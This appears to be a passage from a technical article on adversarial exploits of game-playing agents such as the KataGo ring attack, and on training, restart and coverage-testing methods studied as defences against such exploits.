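The second adversary used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with the passing restriction. The gap in training games is larger, with about one million for the adversary and 57 million for KataGo. The attack therefore took far less computing power than training a rival program would, but still a substantial amount. Hobbyists and professionals had used KataGo for years without finding the weakness.

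The same adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although its search still assumed that it was playing KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since repeated the attack against several programs. The exploit is therefore a general plan that works in many positions and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves.

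### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any amateur, and amateurs beat the adversary, which a public server ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's grade. This cycle describes KataGo's weakness but does not explain it. In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed choice loses to some other choice, but in the game described above, KataGo could have saved the ring and won with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find.

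Such circles can arise by accident. An earlier form of the attack worked against strong versions of KataGo but increasingly failed against a weak one. The expert who analysed the games found no sign that the weak version detected the danger. It made more defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save its large group.

The mistakes come from KataGo's network, and more search corrects only some of them. The expert chose ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win, and gave it more visits. It found a correct move in none of them at 1,600 visits, in five at 50,000 and in eight at 500,000. But adversaries trained against more search set traps that require looking further ahead. When KataGo used ten million visits, the decisive mistake came about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves at low search. In five positions from games that KataGo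 had lost at one million visits, it still missed the right move with a billion.

The evidence suggests that KataGo falls for the passing trick because positions where it works were rare in training. KataGo's self-play uses a search of at least 100 visits per move, which is enough to resist the trick, and its network learns to imitate that search. If such positions had been common, the network should have learned not to pass. Wang and colleagues also conjecture that these games differ greatly from those in self-play. KataGo's network is capable of learning the right answer, since the adversary's much smaller network predicted the final score to within about 2 points on its second-to-last move, while KataGo's was off by about 220.

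The ring is harder to explain. David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks the network cannot detect when it has gone all the way round the ring. The network passes information about liberties from each stone to its neighbours, so in a ring it may count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape itself matters by changing one or two stones to break the ring. The changes left the score almost the same and did not affect which groups were safe or which move was best, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The difference showed up most clearly in a few channels of the 26th of about 40 layers. When the researchers made a similar change on a board where the ring was already broken, those channels did not show this difference.

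KataGo's error depends on the ring. The board with the broken ring looks just as strange overall, so strangeness alone cannot explain the error. The test cannot show why the network failed to learn about rings. Rings are very uncommon in normal play, so the network may have seen too few examples, or the shape may be unusually hard for it to learn.

Other tactics show that some features are hard for Go networks to learn. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and a stone far away can decide whether it escapes. Beginners learn ladders early, yet many Go programs misread them even with thousands of visits. KataGo handles them because Wu gave it a separate, hand-written ladder reader. The data explanation could still account for some of this difficulty, since strong players seldom play a ladder out to the end.

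The ring also fits the pattern of a self-protecting error, because a copy that rates a ring as safe is unlikely to play the dozens of moves needed to surround it. One test would be to count the rings in KataGo's self-play games and check how often the opponent could have captured one but did not try. Wang and colleagues report no such count. The most direct test is to add ring positions to the training data, as KataGo's developers later did.

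### Games where the right answer is known

In some small games, a simple program can compute the best move, so researchers can measure an agent's mistakes exactly. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-type agent on Nim. Players of Nim take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The rule for perfect play is short and uses the heap sizes written in binary, one above another. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, that player wins by making every count even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the nine.

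The agent's network became much worse at predicting the winner as the number of heaps grew.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Positions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, the same as guessing |

Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to the rule that determines who wins a Nim position. Adding or removing one counter in any heap can reverse the result, so a network can learn almost nothing about a position from similar ones. In Go and chess, positions that look alike usually have similar values.

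More search did not always help. In the example with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight counters, which loses. After four million simulations, the search had spent about 0.0002% of them on the winning move. Zhou and Riis found a similar failure in Leela Chess Zero, which examined more than a million positions and still missed a forced checkmate in five moves. That position came from a game against another program.

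The Nim mistake illustrates the difference between playing imperfectly and being exploitable. The game begins with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the agent makes the mistake after the first player takes two counters from the heap of seven. The first player can always win from the start by taking the whole heap of nine, so an agent that moves second already loses to a best response. Missing a win that only a weaker opening allows doesn't make the agent more exploitable. Zhou and Riis accordingly distinguish a "champion", which gets the best possible result from the normal start, from an "expert", which finds the best move in every legal position.

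Two further experiments on the five-heap game aimed to separate the effects of representation and exploration. The first replaced the network with a table that stores each position separately, and kept the training loop unchanged. The table chose the right move about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network. The second changed the rules so that each player owned particular heaps and did best by always taking one counter. The network learned this within ten rounds of training.

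These results support Zhou and Riis's view that the network is the main obstacle, but they don't rule out other causes. The table was no better than the network at predicting the winner. The table can represent perfect play, so its remaining mistakes must come from the games it learned from. The altered game has such a simple strategy that almost any method would learn it quickly.

Giving the network more information can make the rule easier to learn. According to *NIM*, a demonstration page at Queen Mary University of London, a network that receives only the current position stays near chance, while one that also receives the previous position can learn how to answer the last move. But *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) reports that adding recent positions did not help its agent play Chomp on rectangular boards. In Chomp, players bite rectangular pieces out of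 a grid and try to avoid the poisoned corner.

They had more success when they kept self-play and search but also trained the network on an exact solver's best moves. The table shows how often the agent then made a best move over full games, and how many of 60 games it played without a mistake.

| Game | Self-play alone | With solver's moves | Perfect games, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 61% | 95% | 0 and 34 |
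| Chomp, 10×11 | 47% | 100% | 0 and 60 |
| Connect Four | 79% | 85% | 0 and 0 |

On the 10×11 board, then, the network could represent everything it needed to play a whole game perfectly, but self-play had failed to teach it. The network had become a champion on this board but not an expert, since it still chose a best move in only 83% of positions that the researchers produced by random play.

In Chomp, the agent trained by self-play alone made its first mistake on the opening move in every game. The opening position occurs in every training game, so rare positions cannot be the whole explanation for its mistakes. The agent probably misplays the opening because a winning first move leads to a win only if the right moves follow. If it keeps making mistakes later, good openings lose in its training games, and more visits to the starting position won't fix the problem. This matches the theory's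 requirement that data cover actions and their consequences as well as states.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes a newer kind of attack, in which an adversary removes some of the victim's available actions during play. An ordinary opponent cannot delete legal moves, so this attack goes beyond adversarially reachable states. The experiments covered five learning algorithms and seven environments, including several versions of poker. In the Leduc poker family, a trained adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The most damaging removals occurred at important decisions that the victim reached often, and the victims did not recover with further training.

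## Does adding the missing states to training remove the exploits?

If KataGo loses to the ring attack because rings are missing from its self-play games, adding rings to those games should stop the attack. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) recounts an early experiment on simulated robots, in which researchers gave a victim extra training against the adversary that had beaten it. The victim learned to beat that adversary, but it lost to a new one trained by the same method and played worse against ordinary opponents. KataGo's developers have since run a much larger test.

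### Training KataGo on ring positions

Beginning in December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions that its developers had written by hand to match the original adversary's strategy. Online players then found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged. The developers added these too, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

Even these small shares greatly reduce the density ratio. If an adversary reaches one of the added positions in every game and self-play never does, the ratio for the set of added positions is infinite. Starting 0.08% of training games from these positions lowers it to 1,250, and starting 0.3% lowers it to about 333.

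The original adversary could no longer win. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against the May 2023 version, and it won 47% of games. Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later versions. The table shows how often the adversaries won at two levels of search.

| KataGo version | 4,096 visits per move | 65,536 visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no ring training | 97% | – |
| May 2023, 5 months of ring training | 47% | – |
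| December 2023, 1 year | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024, 1.4 years | 75% | 56% |

These results show that more than a year of ring training had not removed KataGo's weakness. The rising numbers don't mean that the weakness grew, because each row has a different adversary. In February 2024, the developers added positions from the adversary that had beaten the December version, but the next adversary won with a larger, more elongated ring.

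Adapting an old attack took far less computing than training KataGo. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version started from the one trained a year earlier and needed about 290 more V100 GPU-days. KataGo's own training between December 2023 and May 2024 took about 8,000 V100 GPU-days, most of them spent on ordinary games.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. Go has a "superko" rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. Superko forbids the recapture, so an adversary group that had looked dead survives. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

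KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. Similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games, but superko almost never matters there and the gift does no harm. The network has therefore probably learned a pattern that is right in nearly all its training data but wrong in the rare case the adversary creates. More ordinary games would strengthen that pattern.

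### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers care mainly about its overall strength, so they use few ring positions. Tseng and colleagues tested a stronger treatment, starting from the version of June 2022 and the original ring adversary:

1. The victim trains until its results stop improving. It plays 18% of its games against a fixed copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
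2. The adversary then trains against the improved victim, until it wins most games or uses up its computing budget.
3. The two steps repeat, for nine rounds in all.

In step 1, the data cover the latest adversary well because games against it make up 18% of training. As long as the victim's own play doesn't change much, no situation is more than 1/0.18, or about 5.6, times as common in games against this adversary as in the training data. In theory, a victim with a small average error on such data can lose little to this opponent. Consistent with this, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained on. It rarely reached 100%, although the adversary is a very weak player.

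The last adversary still won 59% of games against the last victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the adversary took 26% as much computing power as training the victim. Forgetting doesn't explain these losses, because the victim's buffer was large enough to hold data from every round and the victim still beat all the earlier adversaries.

All nine adversaries built rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human, because the defence is always to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured.

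The researchers also tested the final victim against an attacker that had taken no part in the nine rounds. They trained an early version of the original adversary, from before it had discovered rings, against the final victim. It found its own ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the victim's computing power. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training didn't help. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high levels of search, so the nine rounds had made new attacks harder to find, at least against a victim that searches deeply.

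This protection came with weaker play. The undefended KataGo of June 2022 beat the final victim in 66% of games when each used 4,096 visits. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the victim to resist them, which limits how many rounds a developer can run.

### When is a position covered?

These results support part of the coverage explanation. Training on the positions that an adversary uses defeats that adversary. But the victims had trained on many rings and still lost to new ones, so having rings in the training data was not enough to protect them.

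The difficulty is deciding what counts as one state. If every board position counts separately, the training data lack almost all middle-game positions, including the ones KataGo plays well. If all rings of stones count as one state, the data look adequate, but an adversary can choose the kind of ring that the network evaluates least accurately.

Suppose that 0.3% of the training positions contain a ring, and that the network evaluates these positions correctly except those with one kind of ring, which makes up a thousandth of the rings in the data. In those positions, the network predicts a certain win but the agent loses, an error of 2. The bound for a fixed agent is the density ratio multiplied by the average error on the data. The table applies it to an adversary that builds this kind of ring in every game.

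| What counts as one state | Density ratio | Average error on the data | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ring | 333 | 0.000006 | 0.002 |
| This kind of ring | 333,000 | 0.000006 | 2 |

The first row is wrong by a factor of 1,000. The calculation is valid only if the network's error is about the same for all the positions counted together, or if the adversary can't choose among them. Counting ring positions in the data therefore overstates coverage when the network doesn't carry over what it learns from one kind of ring to another.

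The right way to group positions depends on the network and can change during training. People see one pattern in all these rings, but the victims' results suggest that their networks had learned several separate patterns, with gaps between them.

It is less clear whether training on more kinds of ring would eventually remove the exploits. Tseng and colleagues think it might, because defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks. But this type of network, trained in this way, may keep learning special cases instead of the rule a beginner learns. Nine rounds are too few to tell which is right, since the later adversaries did need more training than the first.

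### Changing the network instead of the data

KataGo's developer suspected that the network's design caused the vulnerability. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of points and so may learn local rules that fail on large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, entirely on its own self-play games. It played at about the level of the best humans when it used 32,768 visits per move, and won two of three games against professionals.

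The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11, where the ring is not very large. The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional design, so the researchers suspect self-play instead. A deeper transformer might still do better.

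The type of network seems to affect how vulnerable an agent is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games with rings, it reduced the original adversary's chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But this adversary had learned to beat a different program. The seeded versions of KataGo also did well against it, then lost to retrained adversaries.

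KataGo has changed since these tests. Its training run had passed 93 million games by April 2026, according to KataGo's training site, and two strong new networks appeared that spring. Around August 2026, the developers released a transformer-based network. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, says this network misreads complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have tested the 2025 or 2026 networks against newly trained adversaries and published the results, so it is unclear how exploitable the current KataGo is. The earlier transformer's losses suggest that the new design may not have solved the problem.

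### Starting games from stored positions

Hand-written positions help only with weaknesses that someone has already found. A more general approach is to change the restart distribution so that self-play begins in many parts of the game without anyone choosing them.

KataGo already does some of this. It picks the first few moves of a game directly from its network, without search, and sometimes branches off by playing a different move from the one in an earlier game. These changes mostly affect the opening. Go-Exploit, the method that Trudeau and Bowling propose for AlphaZero, reaches later positions:

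1. The program keeps an archive of positions, which at first holds only the normal start.
2. Each self-play game begins at the normal start with a fixed probability, and otherwise at a position drawn at random from the archive.
3. The program plays on in the usual way, with noise in the search and some random choice in the first few moves. The random choices now come a few moves after the restart, which may be deep in the game.
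4. The program adds the positions from the finished game to the archive.

A second version fills the archive from separate games that begin at the normal start, and the program stores every position the search considered as well as those that arose on the board. Trudeau and Bowling tested two archives for each version. The archive of visited positions kept either all of them or only the latest. The archive of search positions kept either the latest or a random sample from all of training.

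Archiving searched positions, rather than only visited ones, could help correct self-protecting errors. In the earlier example, a copy that wrongly evaluates provoking as a certain loss never provokes late in the game, but its search still spends about 10 of 1,600 simulations on the move. Each simulation adds about one position to the search tree, so if a game has 50 searches of this size, about one stored position in 8,000 lies in the line that the copy avoids. If half of all games start from the archive, about one game in 16,000 would begin in that line, compared with none in ordinary self-play. The results of these games could correct the error. An archive of visited positions would not help, because the copy never visits the line.

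This works only if the search gets far enough into the line. Surrounding a ring takes dozens of moves, and a search with ten simulations per move won't reach that far ahead. Repeated restarts could reach deeper positions in stages if stored positions also came from restarted games, but the version with search positions stores them only from games that begin at the normal start.

Trudeau and Bowling ran each method 30 times on Connect Four and on 9×9 Go. Go-Exploit reached many more distinct positions late in the game and fewer early on. The table shows the range over Go-Exploit's four versions. The error is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the result, measured in new games from the normal start.

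| Measure | AlphaZero | Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Error on visited positions, Connect Four | 0.196 | 0.151–0.170 |
| Error on visited positions, 9×9 Go | 0.293 | 0.214–0.241 |
| Error on searched positions, Connect Four | 0.161 | 0.108–0.136 |
| Error on searched positions, 9×9 Go | 0.244 | 0.165–0.179 |
| Go-Exploit's score against AlphaZero, Connect Four | – | 59–64% |
| Go-Exploit's score against AlphaZero, 9×9 Go | – | 64–67% |

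Go-Exploit was more accurate than AlphaZero even in games from the normal start, the only kind AlphaZero had trained on. Better coverage may not be the only reason. Games that begin in the middle are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many games in the same amount of training, and each finished game gives the network an independent result to learn from. The experiments don't separate the two effects.

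### Starting from the agent's worst mistakes

Go-Exploit picks stored positions at random, so it spends more and more of its games on positions that the agent already plays well. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, choose positions where the agent's expectations turned out to be wrong. They define the regret of the position sₜ in a finished game as

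R(sₜ) = 1/(T − t) × Σ (V(sᵢ) − z)², summed over i from t to T.

Here z is the final result, T is the last step of the game, and V(sᵢ) is the search's value for the move the agent chose at step i. If wins count +1 and losses −1, an agent that rates its position at +0.9 until it loses has a squared error of 1.9², or 3.61, at each move. The regret is high when the misjudgement lasts for the rest of the game, and lower when the agent soon corrects it.

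The method works as follows:

1. After each game, an extra part of the network ranks all the positions in the game and in its search trees by how much regret it expects.
2. The program takes the top position. If it occurred in the game, the formula gives its regret. If it occurred only in the search, another part of the network estimates the regret.
3. The position enters a buffer of 100 if there is room or if its regret exceeds the lowest one there, which it then replaces.
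4. Half of all games start from the buffer. The chance of choosing a position is proportional to the tenth power of its regret, so a position with twice the regret is about 1,000 times as likely to come up.
5. After each replay, the program sets the position's regret to the average of the old value and the new one.

Step 1 uses a ranking because regret itself is hard to predict. Most positions have almost no regret, and high regret falls as the agent learns. In 9×9 Go, the average regret of a position fell from 0.655 when it entered the buffer to 0.296 when it left.

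Tsai and colleagues compared regret-guided restarts with AlphaZero and Go-Exploit on 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex. On average, the method scored 77 Elo points higher than AlphaZero and 89 higher than Go-Exploit. Elo is a rating system for games, and a 77-point lead corresponds to a score of about 61%. They then used each method to train an already strong 9×9 Go network for 40 more rounds. The network's win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2% with regret-guided restarts, but was 70.2% with ordinary AlphaZero training and 69.2% with Go-Exploit.

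In terms of the bound for a fixed agent, Go-Exploit adds data in more places, while the regret method adds data where the error is large. But the regret method can measure only errors that affect self-play results. If both copies of KataGo wrongly rate a ring as safe, the ring survives and the game ends as they predicted. The regret is then close to zero, so the position doesn't enter the buffer. The part of the network that estimates regret for searched positions learns from these same results and would probably miss the error too.

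### Does stronger play mean fewer exploits?

Go-Exploit and regret-guided restarts improved playing strength, as measured against other programs that were trying to play well. An adversary looks for positions that such programs rarely reach, so an agent can win more of its ordinary games and remain just as easy to exploit, as KataGo did when it went from strong to superhuman.

Playing strength and resistance to exploits can also move in opposite directions. The victim trained over the nine rounds was weaker than the original KataGo in ordinary games but better at resisting ring attacks, so developers looking only at its rating would have judged the defence a failure.

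Tseng and colleagues propose three standards for robustness. The first is that an agent should not make losing blunders that a person with ordinary skill would avoid. The second is that an adversary should need a great deal of computing power to learn to beat it, and the third is that the agent should quickly overcome its weaknesses when it gets more time to search. All the defended programs failed the first standard, because an amateur can defend against every one of the attacks. Whether they met the other two depends on the adversary. The final victim of the nine rounds overcame the fresh adversary when given eight times as much search, but the last of the nine adversaries still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

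To apply the second standard, a tester has to train a new adversary against the finished agent, because testing with an old one shows only whether the agent has learned to deal with that opponent. For Go-Exploit and regret-guided restarts, the obvious experiment is to attack agents trained with and without restarts, using the same computing budget, and compare how soon the adversaries succeed.

### Restarts in games where exploitability can be computed

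Lanier and colleagues avoided the need for an adversary by using games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Their method, Data-Augmented Game Starts, takes starting positions from recorded games by competent players. If d₀ is the normal distribution of starting states and d_D picks a state at random from the records, training games begin from

(1 − β)d₀ + βd_D,

where β is the share of games that start from a recorded state. The records need only the states, not the players' actions, and the players need not have good strategies. They only have to be skilled enough to reach the states that matter.

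The researchers started with Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and a small version of Goofspiel, a card game with simultaneous bids. To make exploration difficult, they replaced each decision with a walk across a grid. The agent chooses an action by reaching that action's square, and it has exactly as many steps as the shortest path requires. If it runs out of steps before reaching a square, it forfeits the game.

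At each step, at most two of the agent's five options bring it closer to a given square. An agent that moves at random therefore reaches a square 10 steps away at most once in about 9,500 attempts, and one 20 steps away at most once in 91 million. The walks don't change the strategy of the card game, so the researchers could convert each trained agent into a policy for the original game and calculate its exploitability. The records came from 1,000 games by a program that walked perfectly but chose its actions in the card game at random.

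Without the walks, ordinary self-play and self-play with restarts both reached low exploitability. With walks of 10 steps in Goofspiel, ordinary self-play stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6, while self-play with restarts got much lower. With walks of 20 steps, ordinary self-play stayed near 6.0, having learned essentially nothing, while self-play with restarts kept improving. The pattern was the same in Kuhn poker. In Goofspiel, starting every game from a recorded state worked better than starting only half of them that way, probably because agents that began at the normal start usually forfeited and learned little.

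This is direct evidence that supplying missing states can reduce exploitability, but KataGo's gap has a different cause. The card-game agents missed states because they lacked the skill to reach them, and the records contained every important choice in the game. KataGo can easily build a ring but has no reason to attack one. Records of human games would help little, because rings are very uncommon in them too.

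### How restarts can distort games with hidden information

In Go, the best move depends only on the position, so restarting from a position doesn't change what the agent should learn there. In a card game, a player must also estimate what the opponent is hiding, and restarts can make that estimate wrong. Lanier and colleagues prove this with a game in which the second player chooses without seeing the first player's choice. The table gives the first player's payoff.

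| | Second player: a₁ | Second player: a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: a₁** | −1 | 1 |
| **First player: a₂** | 1 | −10 |

At the equilibrium, each player chooses a₁ with probability 11/13, or about 85%, and the value is −9/13. The second player mixes because both of its actions then give the same expected payoff.

Now suppose the recorded games come from players who chose at random. Half of the recorded states are the start of the game. In the other half, the second player is about to choose, and the first player has picked a₁ and a₂ equally often. When a game restarts in one of these states, the first player gets an average of (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5 if the second player chooses a₂, and (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 if it chooses a₁. The second player therefore prefers a₂, and because it can't tell a restarted game from a normal one, it chooses a₂ more often in both.

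If every training game starts from a recorded state, the second player faces a₁ only 75% of the time, even if the first player always chooses a₁ when it gets the chance. The second player needs to face a₁ 85% of the time for its own a₁ to be worthwhile, so it always plays a₂, and the first player responds by always playing a₁. In the real game, the first player's policy then has an exploitability of 4/13 and the second player's has 22/13, an average of 1. In the researchers' experiments, agents trained this way settled above 0.7, while ordinary self-play came close to zero.

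The remedy is to add a marker to each observation that is 0 in games from the normal start and 1 in restarted games. A policy can then play each kind of game differently, and changing its play in one doesn't affect its results in the other. Lanier and colleagues prove that the part of an equilibrium policy used when the marker is 0 is an equilibrium of the original game. The network still shares what it learns across both kinds of game, such as how to walk to a square. With the marker in place and half of the games restarted, the agents explored well and avoided most of the bias, even with walks of 20 steps.

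The problem does not arise in every game with hidden information. In Kuhn poker and Goofspiel, the researchers saw little sign of bias even when all games started from the records.

### Training against many opponents

Restarts change where games begin, but the agent still plays a copy of itself, so population training gives it other opponents. In the version that Czempin and Gleave tested, a main agent trains against n opponents, each with its own network and a different random initialisation. The opponents train against a fixed copy of the main agent, then the main agent trains against fixed copies of all of them, and the two phases repeat. Like an outside adversary, such an opponent may enter a line that a copy of the main agent would avoid. This removes one cause of self-protecting errors if the opponents find different lines to try.

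The experiments used two simple games. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a light beam. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to overtake victims that had trained for 25 million steps by ordinary self-play. They needed almost twice as many steps against a victim trained with 80 opponents, but this defence took 81 times as much training because every opponent trained for as long as the main agent. Each additional opponent also helped less as the population grew.

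With enough training, the adversaries overtook the victims from population training, but their average results against the self-play victims got worse after 20 million steps. At the end of the 50-million-step attack, self-play therefore looks like the better defence, but Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an adversary against a self-play victim is less stable. The self-play victims also varied widely in how easy they were to exploit, so the results depend heavily on which training runs are attacked.

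In the second game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out by watching. Training against two opponents was enough to force adversaries to train at least as long as the victim before they did better than its training opponents had. Populations of 4, 8 or 16 gave no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game has rather than on its number of states. If so, population training could be practical in some very large games. Go is probably not an easy case, though, because in the ring attacks, small variations on one strategy were enough to defeat the defence.

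More elaborate methods choose training opponents more carefully. Policy-space response oracles, introduced in 2017, repeatedly add a new policy trained as an approximate best response to a mixture of the existing ones. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar trained in a large league whose members had different objectives. Tseng and colleagues suggest that such methods, or the one behind the Stratego program DeepNash, might find and remove attacks like the ring during training. In Go, each new opponent would still have to discover the ring on its own, and the original adversary needed about 2,200 V100 days to learn to exploit it well.

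## Can a coverage measure show where an agent will fail before anyone attacks it?

KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training only after an adversary had won with them. A coverage measure could let developers act sooner if it showed which positions an attacker would use. They would apply it to the finished agent and the record of its training games to rank the adversarially reachable states by how much an opponent could gain from them. They could then examine the top-ranked states or start training games from them.

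A coverage measure should rank a state near the top if an opponent can bring it about and the agent badly misjudges it. A state's rarity in training is some evidence of misjudgement, since Neumann and Gros found that AlphaZero's value network was less accurate on rarer states. But they measured an average trend, and most rare states do an agent no harm, so a useful measure has to pick out the few that do.

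### Why an exact measure would amount to an attack

We could find the highest probability with which any opponent can reach a particular state by training an opponent against the frozen agent with a reward of 1 for reaching that state. Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries against KataGo in much the same way, but rewarded them for winning. Finding the largest density ratio, C, exactly would take even more searching, because C is a maximum over all states as well as all opponents.

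Even someone who knew the agent's error δ in every state would still have to search for an attack. The best response is the opponent that maximizes the total of these errors over a game, so anyone who could work out exactly which states matter most would already have the strongest possible attack.

The density ratio is much easier to calculate for a line of play that someone has already proposed, because the network gives the probability that the agent's copy would choose each of the opponent's moves. The result is only approximate, since earlier versions of the agent played most of the training games. A harmless line can also have as large a ratio as an exploitable one, and the calculation doesn't identify which lines to try.

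Researchers have therefore used substitutes that are easier to compute, mostly to look for ordinary failures and not for exploits.

### Estimating how rare a state is

Counting visits doesn't work in Go, because nearly every middle-game position has a count of zero, whether or not it is exploitable. A density model avoids this problem by giving a state a high value if the data contain many similar states, even if that exact state never occurred.

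MDPFuzz, a tool that Pang and colleagues published in 2022, uses density models to look for faults in trained agents. It slightly changes the conditions in which an agent starts and then runs the agent. If the change lowered the agent's reward or led to unfamiliar states, MDPFuzz keeps the new conditions and changes them again later. It measures the familiarity of a whole run as

p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …,

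where p(s) is the estimated density of a single state and p(s, s′) that of two successive states. Both estimates come from Gaussian mixture models, which describe data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters.

Pang and colleagues reported that this guidance helped to find more faults. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, came to the opposite conclusion. The original code had serious bugs. In one task, for example, the tool stored each run's final state instead of its starting state, so later tests began where a run had already ended. After Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the bugs, a version without density guidance found more faults in three of the four original tasks.

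They then rewrote MDPFuzz from its published description and ran it on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests each. The version without density guidance found at least as many faults in every task, including 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task and 33% more in a driving simulator. Trying 20 combinations of settings for the density models made little difference. In every task except the driving simulator, MDPFuzz spent more time computing densities than testing the agent.

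Most of the density values were close to either zero or infinity, probably because the formula multiplies one factor for every step of the run. Over 200 steps, a typical factor of 0.9 gives a product of about 0.0000000007, while a typical factor of 1.1 gives about 190 million. A small error in the density model, repeated at every step, can therefore determine whether a run looks familiar or completely new.

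These results count against this way of using density, but they don't test the coverage theory directly. MDPFuzz compares each run with earlier test runs and doesn't use the agent's training data, so a state can be new to MDPFuzz but common in that data, or the reverse.

Gleave and colleagues' experiment with simulated robots comes closer, because it measured how unusual the victim's own network activity was. Random opponents made that activity almost as unusual as the adversary did, yet they hardly ever won at sumo. A developer who investigated every game with unusual activity would therefore have spent much of their time on harmless ones.

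### Deciding which states count as alike

Any density model depends on a notion of similarity. Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measures coverage on a map of visited states. After a set number of training episodes, the t-SNE algorithm places these states on a plane, keeping similar ones close together. A program then divides the plane into a grid, and coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one state.

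Kusari tried this on Cart Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. One version of the training chose starting conditions to fill gaps in coverage. After 1,000 episodes, it had raised coverage by 19.5% and reward per episode by 42.3%, averaged over 50 runs. Coverage and performance improved together, as in the experiments with restarts, but Kusari did not check whether the agent failed in states that belonged to the empty cells.

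The result also depends on cell size, which the user chooses. Ten thousand evenly spread states can fill every cell of a 100×100 grid but at most 1% of a 1,000×1,000 grid. The program also fits the grid to the states visited in training, which is a more serious problem for finding exploits. A region far outside those states isn't on the grid, so it doesn't count as a gap.

Another approach is to group states in which the agent gives each action about the same value, as Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) do in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They divide the values into intervals of a fixed width. With a width of 0.1, the values 0.72 and 0.78 fall in the same interval, but 0.68 falls in the one below. Their method describes each run by the groups it passes through, trains a classifier to recognise faulty runs, and uses the classifier to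 search for more. On Cart Pole and another standard task, the method found significantly more faults than random testing.

Zolfagharian and colleagues reason that an agent that gives two states the same values perceives them as the same. Grouping states by value makes sense for predicting what the agent will do, but it could hide the errors an adversary exploits. KataGo estimates a 99% chance of winning in many positions that are won, and also in positions where it is about to lose a ring. Grouping positions by these estimates puts both kinds in the same large, familiar group. Using the values of individual moves makes the groups finer, but a network that misses the danger to a ring may misjudge all the moves in the same way.

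Software engineers measure coverage differently. They record which lines of a program their tests run, because a test cannot reveal a bug in a line it never runs. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks. It is the share of a network's units that at least one test activates above some threshold.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on the subject. The field assumes that tests that exercise more of a model's behaviour are more likely to reveal errors. But according to the survey, how structural coverage, such as neuron coverage, relates to the aims of testing is an open problem.

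Neuron coverage may not reveal something like the ring weakness. A line of code usually does one job, whereas the effect of a unit in a network depends on what the other units are doing. Ordinary games of Go could activate every unit in KataGo's network at some point, giving 100% neuron coverage, without including a single ring. The tests would then contain no example of the combination of activations that causes the error.

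### Most rare positions are harmless

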